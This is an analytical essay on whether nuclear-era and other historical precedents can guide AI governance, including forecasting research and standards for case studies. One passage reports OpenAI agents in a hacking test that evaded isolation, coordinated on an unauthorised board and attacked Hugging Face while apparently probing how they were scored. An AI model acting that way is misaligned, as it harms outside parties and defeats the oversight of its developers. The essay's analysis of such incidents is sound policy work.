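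Even a reliable record of computation would not show whether the resulting model was safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification uses physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. Baker's approach could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a requirement that models be safe.

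Baker's history of the IAEA also shows how a weak system can improve. The agency's early inspections covered only sites that governments declared. Iraq worked on a bomb in buildings next to inspected ones, and outsiders learned how close it had come only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. By 1997 the IAEA had a model agreement that gave inspectors more power to look for secret sites. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can extend later.

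This lesson applies only if the first serious failure is survivable and leaves time for repairs. Iraq had not finished a bomb when the war exposed its programme, and the IAEA could spend six years on the remedy. A developer that evaded an early AI inspection system might train a dangerous model and copy it within months. Baker's advice to give the first system flexible powers would help only if governments used those powers quickly.

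Recent experience with chip controls comes mainly from American export restrictions, which are meant to deny chips to China, not to verify how anyone uses them. After the first broad restrictions of October 2022, the American chipmaker Nvidia sold China modified chips that stayed just within the limits, and the United States tightened the rules a year later. By August 2026, Nvidia's sales forecast included no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. This suggests that governments can cut off a large part of the chip trade, although Chinese policy may also have contributed.

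Chinese developers have still produced strong models and released their weights. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its new model on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The leading American model scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page for it (*Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The export restrictions may have widened the gap, or it might have existed anyway. The release is clearer evidence of the limits of chip controls, which can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

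The history of fissile material gives some support to monitoring the largest training runs for a limited time, but very little to the hope that controlling chips could keep a capability from spreading for decades.

### A list of differences, five years later

In March 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed eleven ways in which the early nuclear age is a poor analogy for AI, seven concerning the technologies and four concerning the historical moment. They were comparing the AI of 2021 with the nuclear technology of 1943 to 1951, and some of the contrasts look different in late 2026.

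They wrote that private companies were leading AI development and would probably keep doing so whatever governments did, whereas states had controlled and funded nuclear technology. Companies still lead. Four of them planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Governments have become more involved, but the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The difference between AI and nuclear technology matters less for inspection than it might seem, because nuclear verification also covers private businesses, as Baker notes.

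The difference in secrecy between AI and nuclear technology has narrowed among the leading AI developers since 2021, when AI was more public and more widely held than nuclear technology had been. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outsiders could examine the papers but not use the model. Other companies, such as Xiaomi, publish their models' weights. Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy can mislead a government about its own options therefore applies better to the most advanced AI than it did in 2021, but it still applies poorly to the rest of AI.

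Whether AI has high barriers to entry depends on the date and on what is measured. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the barriers were lower for AI than for nuclear technology. Three years later, Vermeer listed extremely high requirements for technology and expertise among the features the two share. The cost of competing with the leaders has clearly risen. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. But adapting a model that someone else has released costs far less. A lesson that depends on high barriers can therefore carry over to AI if it concerns rivalry between a few leaders, but not if it concerns keeping a technology away from terrorists.

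Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote that the world had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, but that future technologies might not cause such visible harm before governments tried to control them. They added that the risk of AI accidents could seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. An incident in July 2026 weakened this point about accidents more than the one about visible harm.

During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an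 unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The risk of AI accidents is less theoretical than it was in 2021, because there is now a documented case with a real victim. But the attack is closer to a near miss than to Hiroshima, since it did far less damage and it takes some technical knowledge to understand why it was alarming. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That pause by one company is a much smaller step than the United States took in 1946, when it offered, at least on paper, to give up its nuclear monopoly.

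The last difference is in relations between the great powers, which Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 were much less zero-sum than those between the United States and the Soviet Union had been. They also thought the powers had more information about each other. The United States began restricting chip sales to China the following year. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the American account in Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two days before this announcement, the United States had opposed a global regulatory body at the UN. The two powers are evidently willing to talk, but the chip restrictions make it harder to describe their relations in AI as less zero-sum.

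Any comparison of AI with nuclear technology therefore needs to specify a date for both. One country had the bomb in 1946, and five had it by the end of 1964. Lessons from the American monopoly are comparable only if AI has a single leader, while lessons from the 1960s are comparable only if several powers have an interest in keeping others out. AI could come to resemble the 1960s more than the monopoly period.

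### Whether AI is too different for any precedent

Some people would reject every such comparison. Klyman and Piliero write that AI is unlike anything seen before in many critical respects. It is useful in almost every industry, spreads by copying, and changes within months.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests a deeper objection. In every earlier case, people, not the technology, decided whether to obey the rules. Zaidi and Dafoe suspected in 2021 that AI accidents would be harder to manage than nuclear ones, because bombs and reactors are not complex, adaptive systems. If AI agents can coordinate in ways that their developers neither intended nor noticed, a treaty could fail even if every government and company that signed it wanted to comply, a problem no arms control agreement has had to deal with.

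This objection is strong against lessons that depend on the technology staying where people put it. We can learn little from the fence around a reactor about how to contain a system that can find weaknesses in its own containment. Tests of AI systems and investigations like METR's will provide better evidence on that problem than the history of the 1940s.

But many lessons are about people. Whether a government lets inspectors see its secrets, whether officials listen to scientists, and whether a company admits that its product is dangerous depend mostly on the interests and habits of institutions that people still run. Someone who dismisses all precedents must still predict how the US and Chinese governments and a few companies will behave. Any such prediction relies on how governments and companies have behaved before, and leaving the precedents unnamed makes this evidence harder to check.

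After criticising the nuclear analogy, Klyman and Piliero recommend learning from the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited dangerous manoeuvres instead of ships. They think such an agreement lasts longer because it doesn't depend on a particular technology. They may be right, but the agreement at sea worked between navies that could see each other's ships and knew whose they were. Their proposed limits on using AI in influence operations would need some other way to establish who was responsible.

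The reply also depends on people continuing to make the decisions the lesson is about. If companies and governments hand more of those decisions to AI systems, the record of how people behaved will become a poorer guide.

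## How accurate reasoning from precedent has been

Officials used precedents long before researchers wrote case studies for them. History & Policy (2016) calls analogy perhaps the most common way policymakers use history. Historians have examined how analogy influenced American decisions to go to war. Researchers can check accuracy more directly in experiments, but on much simpler problems.

### Korea and Vietnam

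The historian Ernest May wrote in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that makers of foreign policy "ordinarily use history badly" (quoted in RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?*, 2021). He thought they usually picked a recent event and expected the next one to go the same way. In the late 1940s, for example, American planners concluded that South Korea was not worth a war. When North Korea invaded in June 1950, President Truman reversed that position within days. He later wrote that on the flight back to Washington he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors in the 1930s had met little resistance. May argued that these memories overrode the earlier calculation.

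By 1965 the Korean War had itself become a precedent. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to examine President Johnson's decisions that year to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He identified three analogies as the most important: the Korean War; Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 defeat that led France to give up Vietnam.

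Officials tended to pick analogies by surface resemblance and personal experience. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries split between a communist north and a non-communist south. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had handled East Asia at the State Department during the Korean War. George Ball, his deputy, had advised the French government as a lawyer during its war in Indochina and warned that the United States could fail as France had. In October 1964 Ball wrote a memo on why South Vietnam was not Korea, but it did not persuade his colleagues. He noted that the UN had backed the war in Korea, that South Korea had a stable government, and that North Korea had sent an army across the border, whereas the war in South Vietnam was mostly an insurgency.

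Ball also reasoned from a precedent, and he predicted the course of the war much better than they did. The mistake in 1965 was therefore choosing the wrong precedent, and a rule against using history would have ruled out Ball's argument as well as the others.

### Whether leaders decide first

Sceptics think leaders cite history mainly to justify decisions they have already made. A president who wants to send troops for the sake of his reputation can justify it by citing Munich. If the sceptics are right, bad analogies don't explain bad decisions, and teaching officials better history wouldn't improve their choices.

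Khong replies that officials also used these analogies in private, where they had no public to convince. He also argues that the analogies explain which option Johnson chose. Munich was a reason to resist, but it would have been just as good a reason for a much heavier attack. The Korean War was a reason to resist without provoking China, which had entered that war when American forces approached its border. Johnson bombed North Vietnam gradually and did not invade it.

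Officials have to persuade each other as well as the public, so their private use of analogies is weaker evidence than it seems that analogies shaped their decisions. The match between an analogy and the chosen option is better evidence, although Johnson had other reasons to be careful with China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Truman's decision to fight in Korea is harder for the sceptics to explain, since his own planners' policy was not to fight there. But the invasion also gave him new information about what the communist powers were willing to do, so the analogy may not have been the only reason he changed course.

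Neither book can show how often analogies mislead. Vietnam is famous because it went badly, so using it to judge whether analogies work is another case of selecting on the outcome. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, which helped turn some of the president's advisers against the strike. A fair estimate would have to include such cases, as well as decisions leaders made without any analogy.

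### Irrelevant cues

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested the effect of surface resemblance to past events. He gave students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. Some read a version that recalled the Second World War, with refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others read a version that recalled Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall".

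These details had no bearing on whether intervention would work, yet students who read the first version recommended a more forceful response. The two groups did not differ in how much they thought the crisis resembled either war, so the students seem not to have noticed that the details influenced them. Officials might do better, since the students had little time to think and no responsibility for the result. But Khong's account of 1965 suggests that experience and high stakes don't remove the problem.

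### Knowing how it ended

People who study a precedent usually know its outcome, which can distort their view of what caused it. Baruch Fischhoff measured this in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003). Students read a 150-word passage about a historical event or a psychiatric case, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not know what had happened. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different outcome had occurred, and three of these four sentences were false.

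One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The table gives average estimates from groups of 20 students.

| Outcome | Students who did not know the outcome | Students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

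Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome students were given also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Someone looking for the causes of a treaty's success makes a similar judgement about relevance, already knowing the outcome.

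Part of the rise in probability could be reasonable, since a British victory is some evidence that the British had good chances. Fischhoff accepts that nobody can calculate how large the rise should be for a unique war. He avoided this problem in his second experiment by telling people the outcome but asking them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They had no reason to adjust their estimates, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

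Later studies have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. FORRT records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their predictions as closer to what happened than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before, the opposite of what Fischhoff would predict.

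There is also some evidence that people can correct for hindsight when asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85%. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to 49.22%. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size depends on the task and how researchers measure it.

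### Forecasting conflicts with structured analogies

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts that researchers can mark right or wrong. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts by choosing from a list of possible outcomes. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, an attempted company takeover and a quarrel between countries over a river.

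Some experts used their unaided judgement. For the others, Green and Armstrong set out a procedure:

1. The expert lists as many similar past conflicts as they can.
2. They rate how similar each one is to the present conflict.
3. They match the outcome of each past conflict to one of the possible outcomes of the present one.
4. An administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast from these answers.

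| Forecasters | Correct |
|---|---|
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Working together did not make the experts more accurate. Their 32% accuracy was only slightly better than chance. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found the experts little more accurate. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28% of the 68 high-confidence forecasts were right, compared with 41% of the 35 low-confidence ones. That gap could easily be chance in samples this small, but the figures give no reason to trust the confident forecasters more.

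The improvement from 32% to 46% is encouraging but comes from only eight conflicts. If each conflict counts equally, going from entirely wrong to entirely right on one would raise the average by 12.5 points, almost the whole difference. The 60% figure is weaker evidence for the method because the experts in that group were not randomly selected. They may have been better forecasters anyway, or faced conflicts with obvious parallels. The study also tested the procedure as a whole, so it can't show whether the gain came from listing several analogies or from letting someone else draw the conclusion.

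Role-playing was more accurate than analogies in Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. People played the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reached served as the forecast. These forecasts were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies and about a third each for game theorists and unaided experts. Acting out the interaction seems to matter, since Wharton Magazine reports that just thinking about each party's role did not improve accuracy.

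These results apply best to conflicts of a familiar kind. An expert on pay disputes may know dozens, including many with unremarkable outcomes. Someone forecasting whether the United States and China will agree to limit AI has only a few famous treaties and failures to draw on. Predicting what the parties will do is also different from deciding what they should do, since someone can correctly forecast that negotiations will fail without knowing which proposal would have saved them.

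### Old failures and new ones

In an appendix to *GPS-BENCH*, a test of how well language models predict the effects of policies, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) try to connect historical failures with AI policy. They coded 57 cases by hand, 30 of them historical analogues from fields such as aviation, finance and public health. They recorded each case as a chain from a gap in governance, to the movement of a hazard or capability, to the control that failed, to the outcome. In their Ebola case, for example, health authorities did not escalate early signals, the outbreak outran the response, and early control failed because the emergency was declared late.

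The researchers gave each chain one of seven labels for the mechanism of failure. They labeled the Ebola case "governance lag", meaning institutions responded too slowly. Other labels cover rules that nobody can enforce and actors who escape a rule by operating abroad. The researchers also coded a "bottleneck", the link whose repair would have done most to prevent the failure.

When Le and colleagues supplied historical examples from outside AI, accuracy in naming the mechanism of held-out cases rose from 0.75 to 0.83. They call this direct evidence that the same mechanisms recur, but they don't state how many held-out cases there were. Another of their tests used 12 cases. With that many, the rise would be one extra correct answer, from 9 to 10.

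The labels are also uncertain. A language model that saw all 57 chains without the researchers' labels or any examples chose the same mechanism as the researchers 56% of the time, barely more than a simple keyword search (54%). Le and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 for the model, which is weak agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is hard to reconcile with the 56% figure, which would give a kappa of at least 0.45 on the usual formula, because the most common mechanism covers only 11 of the 57 cases. Perhaps they scored the two differently, for instance by allowing for cases with a secondary label. On either figure, the model often disagreed with the researchers.

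Surface resemblance was also a poor guide here. Matching AI cases to historical ones by the similarity of their text found the right mechanism 19% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common one. With two guesses, text matching was right 37% of the time, while a model that used descriptions of the mechanisms was right 86% of the time. This supports comparing how failures happened rather than how similar their descriptions are, although the researchers' own labels defined the right answers.

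The bottleneck matters more than the mechanism for choosing a policy, but its coding is less reliable. Eight of the historical cases had an official inquiry, and the researchers' coding of the bottleneck matched the inquiry's finding in only four. The inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident pointed to a regulator captured by the industry, while the researchers had coded a lack of resilience. The first finding suggests making the regulator independent and the second suggests adding backup systems, so a government could recognise the precedent and still choose the wrong policy.

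The chains also cover only failures and hazards, with no matching set of measures that worked, so they can help an analyst consider what might go wrong with a proposal but not estimate how often a repair succeeds. Le and colleagues describe the appendix as earlier work and do not present it as a new result of the paper. In the main study, accuracy in predicting whether a bill would pass rose from 0.80 to 0.89 when dated events from before its introduction were included, though knowing only the jurisdiction gave 0.86. Those events are the bill's own background, so the result provides little evidence about learning from distant precedents.

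### What is tested and what is only advice

Policymakers complain that scholars are much better at condemning officials for misusing history than at telling them how to use it better, according to the American foreign policy institute FPRI (2016). Some of the available advice is better supported than the rest.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| List several analogies, rate their similarity and let someone else derive the forecast | More accurate than unaided experts, but in only eight conflicts |
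| Have people act out the parties to a conflict | The most accurate method in Green's thesis, for predicting decisions |
| Judge a past episode as if its outcome were unknown | Reduced hindsight bias in one experiment, but Fischhoff found that people could not fully do it |
| Match cases by mechanism, not appearance | Some support from Le and colleagues, measured against their own labels |
| List likenesses and differences before relying on an analogy | Recommended, without a comparable test of accuracy |
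| Ask what new fact would change the decision | Recommended, without a comparable test of accuracy |

The last two come from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, which War on the Rocks still recommends as a guide for officials. Neustadt and May supported their advice with examples such as the new swine flu of 1976, which American health officials compared to the pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make officials change course. It was a good question, but one episode can't show that officials who ask it make better decisions. Ball's memo had already carefully listed differences between Korea and Vietnam, and it did not change the policy.

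The four-step check for whether a lesson carries over to AI is also untested. A trial could randomly assign analysts to use either the check or their unaided judgement to forecast policy disputes whose outcomes they don't know, then compare how accurate their forecasts were. That would test whether the check improves predictions, but finding out whether it leads to better policy would take much longer.

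## Standards a case study should meet before it supports a conclusion

How much evidence a case study needs depends on the claim it is used to support. A claim that something is possible needs far less evidence than a recommendation to governments.

### Five kinds of claim

The table lists five kinds of claim, roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples are about scientists from rival states who work together on safety.

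| Claim | Example | Minimum evidence | Commonest way of overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | Rivals' scientists can work together on nuclear security | One well-documented case | Treating it as likely |
| A mechanism operated once | Knowing each other already helped American and Russian scientists in the 1990s | Evidence for each step, and against at least one serious rival explanation | Treating whatever was present as the cause |
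| It operates under stated conditions | Knowing each other helps when the technology is complex | Cases with and without each condition, including failures and some cases that played no part in choosing the conditions | Presenting conditions drawn from a few cases as if someone had tested them |
| It operates with a known frequency | It leads to cooperation about half the time | Every case in which it could have operated, or a fair sample of them | Writing "usually" about a few chosen cases |
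| Governments should adopt a policy for AI | They should fund exchanges between American and Chinese AI researchers | Evidence that the mechanism works, that its conditions hold for AI, and that the policy beats the alternatives | Going straight from what happened then to what to do now |

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) makes the weakest kind of claim when it calls the satellite consortium "proof of concept" that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. One success is enough to support that claim, but it would take much more evidence to show that a similar consortium for advanced AI would probably succeed.

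Vermeer's advice for RAND has the right form for a claim with stated conditions, but his four technologies can't test whether the conditions matter.

Claims about frequency need the most cases. If a researcher picked three past collaborations at random and all three had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. If the researcher picked them because they were interesting, they would be almost no evidence of the rate.

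A recommendation can fail at more points than the other claims. Suppose a historian is 70% confident that a mechanism produced the outcome. If it did, she thinks there is a 60% chance that its conditions hold for AI, and if they do, a 70% chance that the policy beats the alternatives. Her whole argument then has a 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%, chance of being right. The policy could still be a good idea for other reasons, and a 29% chance may be enough to justify it if it is cheap to try and easy to reverse.

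### Eight standards

Each of these standards prevents a particular error.

1. State the rule for choosing cases. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the author left out cases that would have spoiled the pattern.
2. Fix the questions in advance. An author who writes them afterwards will tend to ask about whatever supports her conclusion.
3. Test at least one serious rival explanation. This stops her from crediting a cause just because it came before the outcome.
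4. Use sources from every main party. Otherwise she may accept one government's account of why another refused.
5. Let readers check the quotations. A quotation can lose its meaning, or its date, as one book copies it from another.
6. Ask a historian of the period to review the draft. A newcomer to the period can easily repeat factual mistakes and interpretations that specialists have abandoned.
7. State the scope conditions. Otherwise readers may apply the lesson to AI when it depended on something that AI lacks.
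8. Name a finding that would reverse the conclusion. An author who can't name one may be counting every possible result as support.

A specialist such as Röhrlich would question a draft that assumed that civilian and military nuclear technology are naturally separate. Someone who has read only summaries of the period would probably miss the problem.

### Letting readers check the evidence

Annotation for transparent inquiry lets readers check the evidence behind a particular sentence. The author attaches digital notes to passages in a published article, and readers see them on the same web page. A note may contain a full citation, an excerpt from the source, a link to it, and an explanation of how it supports the claim (Kapiszewski and Karcher, *Empowering Transparency*, 2021). Excerpts are typically 100 to 150 words, with a translation where necessary, according to SSRC's *Annotating Qualitative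 Social Science*. A repository keeps the notes and, where law and research ethics allow, the sources themselves. The method developed from "active citation", which the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik proposed in 2010.

Such notes are most useful when a conclusion depends heavily on one document. For instance, a note on Gromyko's remark that Stalin would never have given up his bomb could give the whole passage, its date, and the author's reasons for trusting a forty-year-old recollection.

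Scholars who adopted annotation early reported in Kapiszewski and Karcher's symposium that it had helped them find contradictions between their arguments and their evidence. That is plausible, but they were describing their own work, and nobody compared it with similar work that lacked annotations. They also complained that annotating took too much time, and some were unsure how much to annotate. Notes written early can be wasted if the author later cuts the passage.

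A link to the whole document is more useful than an excerpt, because someone who reads 150 words of a ten-page memo can't tell whether the next page contradicts them.

### Grading confidence in a finding

Health researchers already have a method for grading confidence in qualitative findings, called GRADE-CERQual. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to qualitative evidence synthesis findings*, explain that reviewers grade each finding separately, not the review as a whole. They look at four components:

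- methodological limitations, meaning flaws in the design or conduct of the underlying studies
- coherence, or how well the data fit the finding
- adequacy, or how rich and plentiful the data are
- relevance, or how well the studies match the people, setting and subject of the review's question.

The result is a rating of high, moderate, low or very low confidence. High confidence means the finding is highly likely to represent what it describes reasonably well, and very low confidence means it is unclear whether it does.

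In the second paper of the same series, Lewin, Bohren and colleagues (2018) explain how to grade confidence in a finding. Every finding starts at high confidence. Reviewers typically lower it by at least one level for each component that raises serious concerns, and may lower it by one level for several smaller concerns combined. They should avoid counting the same weakness twice. At least two reviewers should discuss each grade and explain it in words, because a numerical score would look more precise than it is.

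One of their examples comes from a review of how health workers treat women in childbirth. Fifteen studies from ten countries supported the finding that some health workers used physical force, and the reviewers kept it at high confidence despite moderate flaws in the studies. Only two studies, with little detail, supported the finding that women had been tied to beds or gagged, so the reviewers gave it very low confidence. That rating reflects how little research there is and doesn't show that restraint is rare. Historians should read gaps in closed archives the same way.

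The method was meant for reviews that combine many studies, but in *Process Evaluation of Teaching Critical Thinking About Health*, two researchers adapted it to grade the main findings of a single study in Rwanda that drew on several kinds of qualitative data. A historian could grade the findings of one case study similarly.

The high starting grade is too generous for claims about historical causes. It is reasonable to believe women's reports of how health workers treated them unless there is a reason for doubt, but a proposed cause of a treaty always has rival explanations. Lewin and colleagues also say that researchers have little experience using the method on more explanatory findings. It would be safer to start causal claims at low confidence and raise the grade only when the evidence counts against a serious rival explanation.

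### An audit of one study

In 2025 a participant in a supervised AI safety research programme wrote a study of three kinds of international technical collaboration. The first is INTELSAT, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The second is exchanges in which American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese and Russian scientists on security. The third is the setting of encryption standards, including an open competition that succeeded and a standard that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened.

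The study selected technologies that had both civilian and military uses or were otherwise sensitive for national security. Together, the cases also had to include both governments and companies, and they cover three kinds of forum: a multilateral body, bilateral exchanges and standard-setting. The study acknowledges that the choice also depended on which sources were public and in English, and on the expertise needed to interpret them.

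The study counts a collaboration as successful if it achieved its stated goals and benefited both sides without sensitive information leaking, and as unsuccessful if the exchange didn't happen or spying succeeded. It doesn't look closely at long-term effects or make strong claims about what would have happened without the collaborations, and it is more candid than many case studies in acknowledging that other factors could explain the results.

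The definition of success is clear but hard to apply, because spies try to leave no trace. In 1999 Christopher Cox's congressional committee alleged that the exchanges with China had helped Chinese spies. The case study concludes that they probably hadn't, relying partly on an assessment of the committee's report by Michael May and colleagues and on an account by Marco Di Capua. These two sources are not independent of each other, because Di Capua was one of May's co-authors. His account also came from Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that took part in the exchanges. The criticisms of the Cox report may well be right even so.

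One of the study's main lessons is that a large gap in capability between countries makes ambitious collaboration easier. The author qualifies this with "may", but also puts a large gap first in a table of factors that make collaboration more feasible. The table below assesses the study against the eight standards, with this claim in mind.

| Standard | What the study does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | States one, but doesn't list the other collaborations that would have qualified | Mostly |
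| Questions fixed in advance | Summarises every case under the same three headings (what the parties shared, safeguards, lessons for AI), none of which is about the gap | Partly |
| Rival explanation | Mentions that other factors may matter, but doesn't test any against the gap | No |
| Sources from every main party | Relies mostly on American accounts, with a little Chinese and Russian scholarship in English | No |
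| Quotations a reader can check | Has 154 notes, many with links or page numbers, though some cite a whole book or report | Mostly |
| Review by a historian | Mentions a supervisor from MIRI, but no historian | No sign of it |
| Scope conditions | States its assumptions about future AI and lists differences from AI after each case | Yes |
| Finding that would reverse the conclusion | Names none | No |

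A historian would probably have caught several factual mistakes in the study. It dates Sputnik to 1954 instead of 1957, and calls Cox a senator although its reference list gives his report as a House document. Those mistakes are harmless, but another affects the argument. To show that satellite launch equipment can help a country build missiles, the study says that Russia's Dnepr missile system came from converted satellite launch stations. Dnepr was actually a satellite launcher made from converted missiles.

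The bigger problem is that the study's own cases don't support the claim about the gap. The United States had a much larger nuclear lead over China than over Russia, yet it shared more sensitive technology with Russia. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought exchanges with China were riskier because its weapons programme was less advanced and had more to gain. A large gap seems to have made cooperation harder in this case.

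The claim rests almost entirely on INTELSAT, where the United States was years ahead and its company Comsat began with 60.1% of the votes. But Comsat also provided most of the initial capital, which could explain its votes just as well as the American lead does. The other founding members were mainly American allies, so their willingness to join is little evidence that rivals would. The encryption competition has the same limitation, because every country that entered it was friendly to the United States.

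Evidence from outside the study also shows that a large gap is not necessary for cooperation between rivals, though it could still help. The United States and the Soviet Union had comparable nuclear arsenals when they ran the Joint Verification Experiment of 1987–88, which tested ways of checking nuclear explosions. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the experiment helped them make progress on arms control.

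Under GRADE-CERQual, the claim would raise serious concerns about coherence, because the nuclear exchanges are evidence for the opposite; about adequacy, because it relies on one case; and about relevance, because that case involved mostly allies and a technology very different from AI. Together, these concerns would lower confidence in the claim from high to very low. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that it is possible for a country that has a large technical lead and pays most of the costs to persuade its allies to join a project it largely controls. It doesn't establish whether a lead makes cooperation between rivals more or less likely.

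The study has better support for its claim that scientists who already know each other can share sensitive safety techniques more easily. It draws on *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), which argues that features of the technology affect whether a state can help another secure its weapons. Participants in the Russian exchanges told interviewers that long familiarity had let the Americans point out unworkable ideas without revealing their own designs. This is direct evidence of how familiarity helped in one case. But the claim that "all of our case studies demonstrate" the importance of such relationships goes too far, because the encryption competition was open to anyone.

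Politics is a serious rival to technical complexity as an explanation. The United States refused to share even an old and simple type of weapon lock with China, so complexity can't have been the only obstacle. Opposition in Washington after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 may have mattered more.

### Whether the standards are too slow for AI policy

One objection to these standards is that nobody working on AI policy has time to meet them. Research in Russian and Chinese archives can take years, if the archives are open at all, while AI changes within months. Governments will make decisions anyway, and a rough case study may be a better guide than whatever history officials happen to remember.

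This is a good argument for publishing quick studies, but not for making strong claims in them. In two weeks, a researcher can show that something is possible using one real case, accurate sources and preferably an hour of a historian's time, without a representative sample. She can also suggest a mechanism if she says she hasn't tested it against a rival explanation.

Several of the standards also take little time to meet. An author needs only an afternoon to write down her selection rule, questions, scope conditions and the finding that would change her mind. Naming such a finding for the claim about capability gaps might well have suggested comparing China with Russia. She could save more time by annotating only the few passages on which her conclusion depends.

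A more troubling version of the objection is that officials ignore cautious studies and listen to confident ones, which probably happens. One partial remedy is to state the limits in the claim itself, not just in the methods section, because a busy reader may see only a summary table.

The evidence a policy needs also depends on how much harm the policy would do if the conclusion behind it were wrong. A government could reasonably fund a few meetings between American and Chinese AI researchers based on the laboratory exchanges, since it could stop at any time. The claim about capability gaps is more dangerous, because someone could take it as a reason to race further ahead in the hope of negotiating later. One satellite consortium of mostly friendly countries is far too little evidence for that.

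## Precedents for agreements between rival states

A close study of one historical episode can take a year or more, so researchers have to choose among candidates. An episode is worth that effort if understanding it better could change a decision that someone still has to make.

### How to rank candidates

Four questions help with the choice:

- **Decision:** who is choosing, and between which options?
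- **Conditions:** did the episode share the circumstances on which that decision depends?
- **Sources:** is there important evidence that earlier researchers haven't used?
- **Influence:** could the answer be convincing enough to change what the decision-maker does?

The last question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a government can seek one of two agreements with a rival. An ambitious agreement (A) is worth 10 if some condition holds, such as the rival reporting honestly, and nothing if it doesn't. A modest agreement (B) is worth 5 either way. The government thinks the condition has a 0.4 probability of holding, so A is worth 4 on average and the government chooses B.

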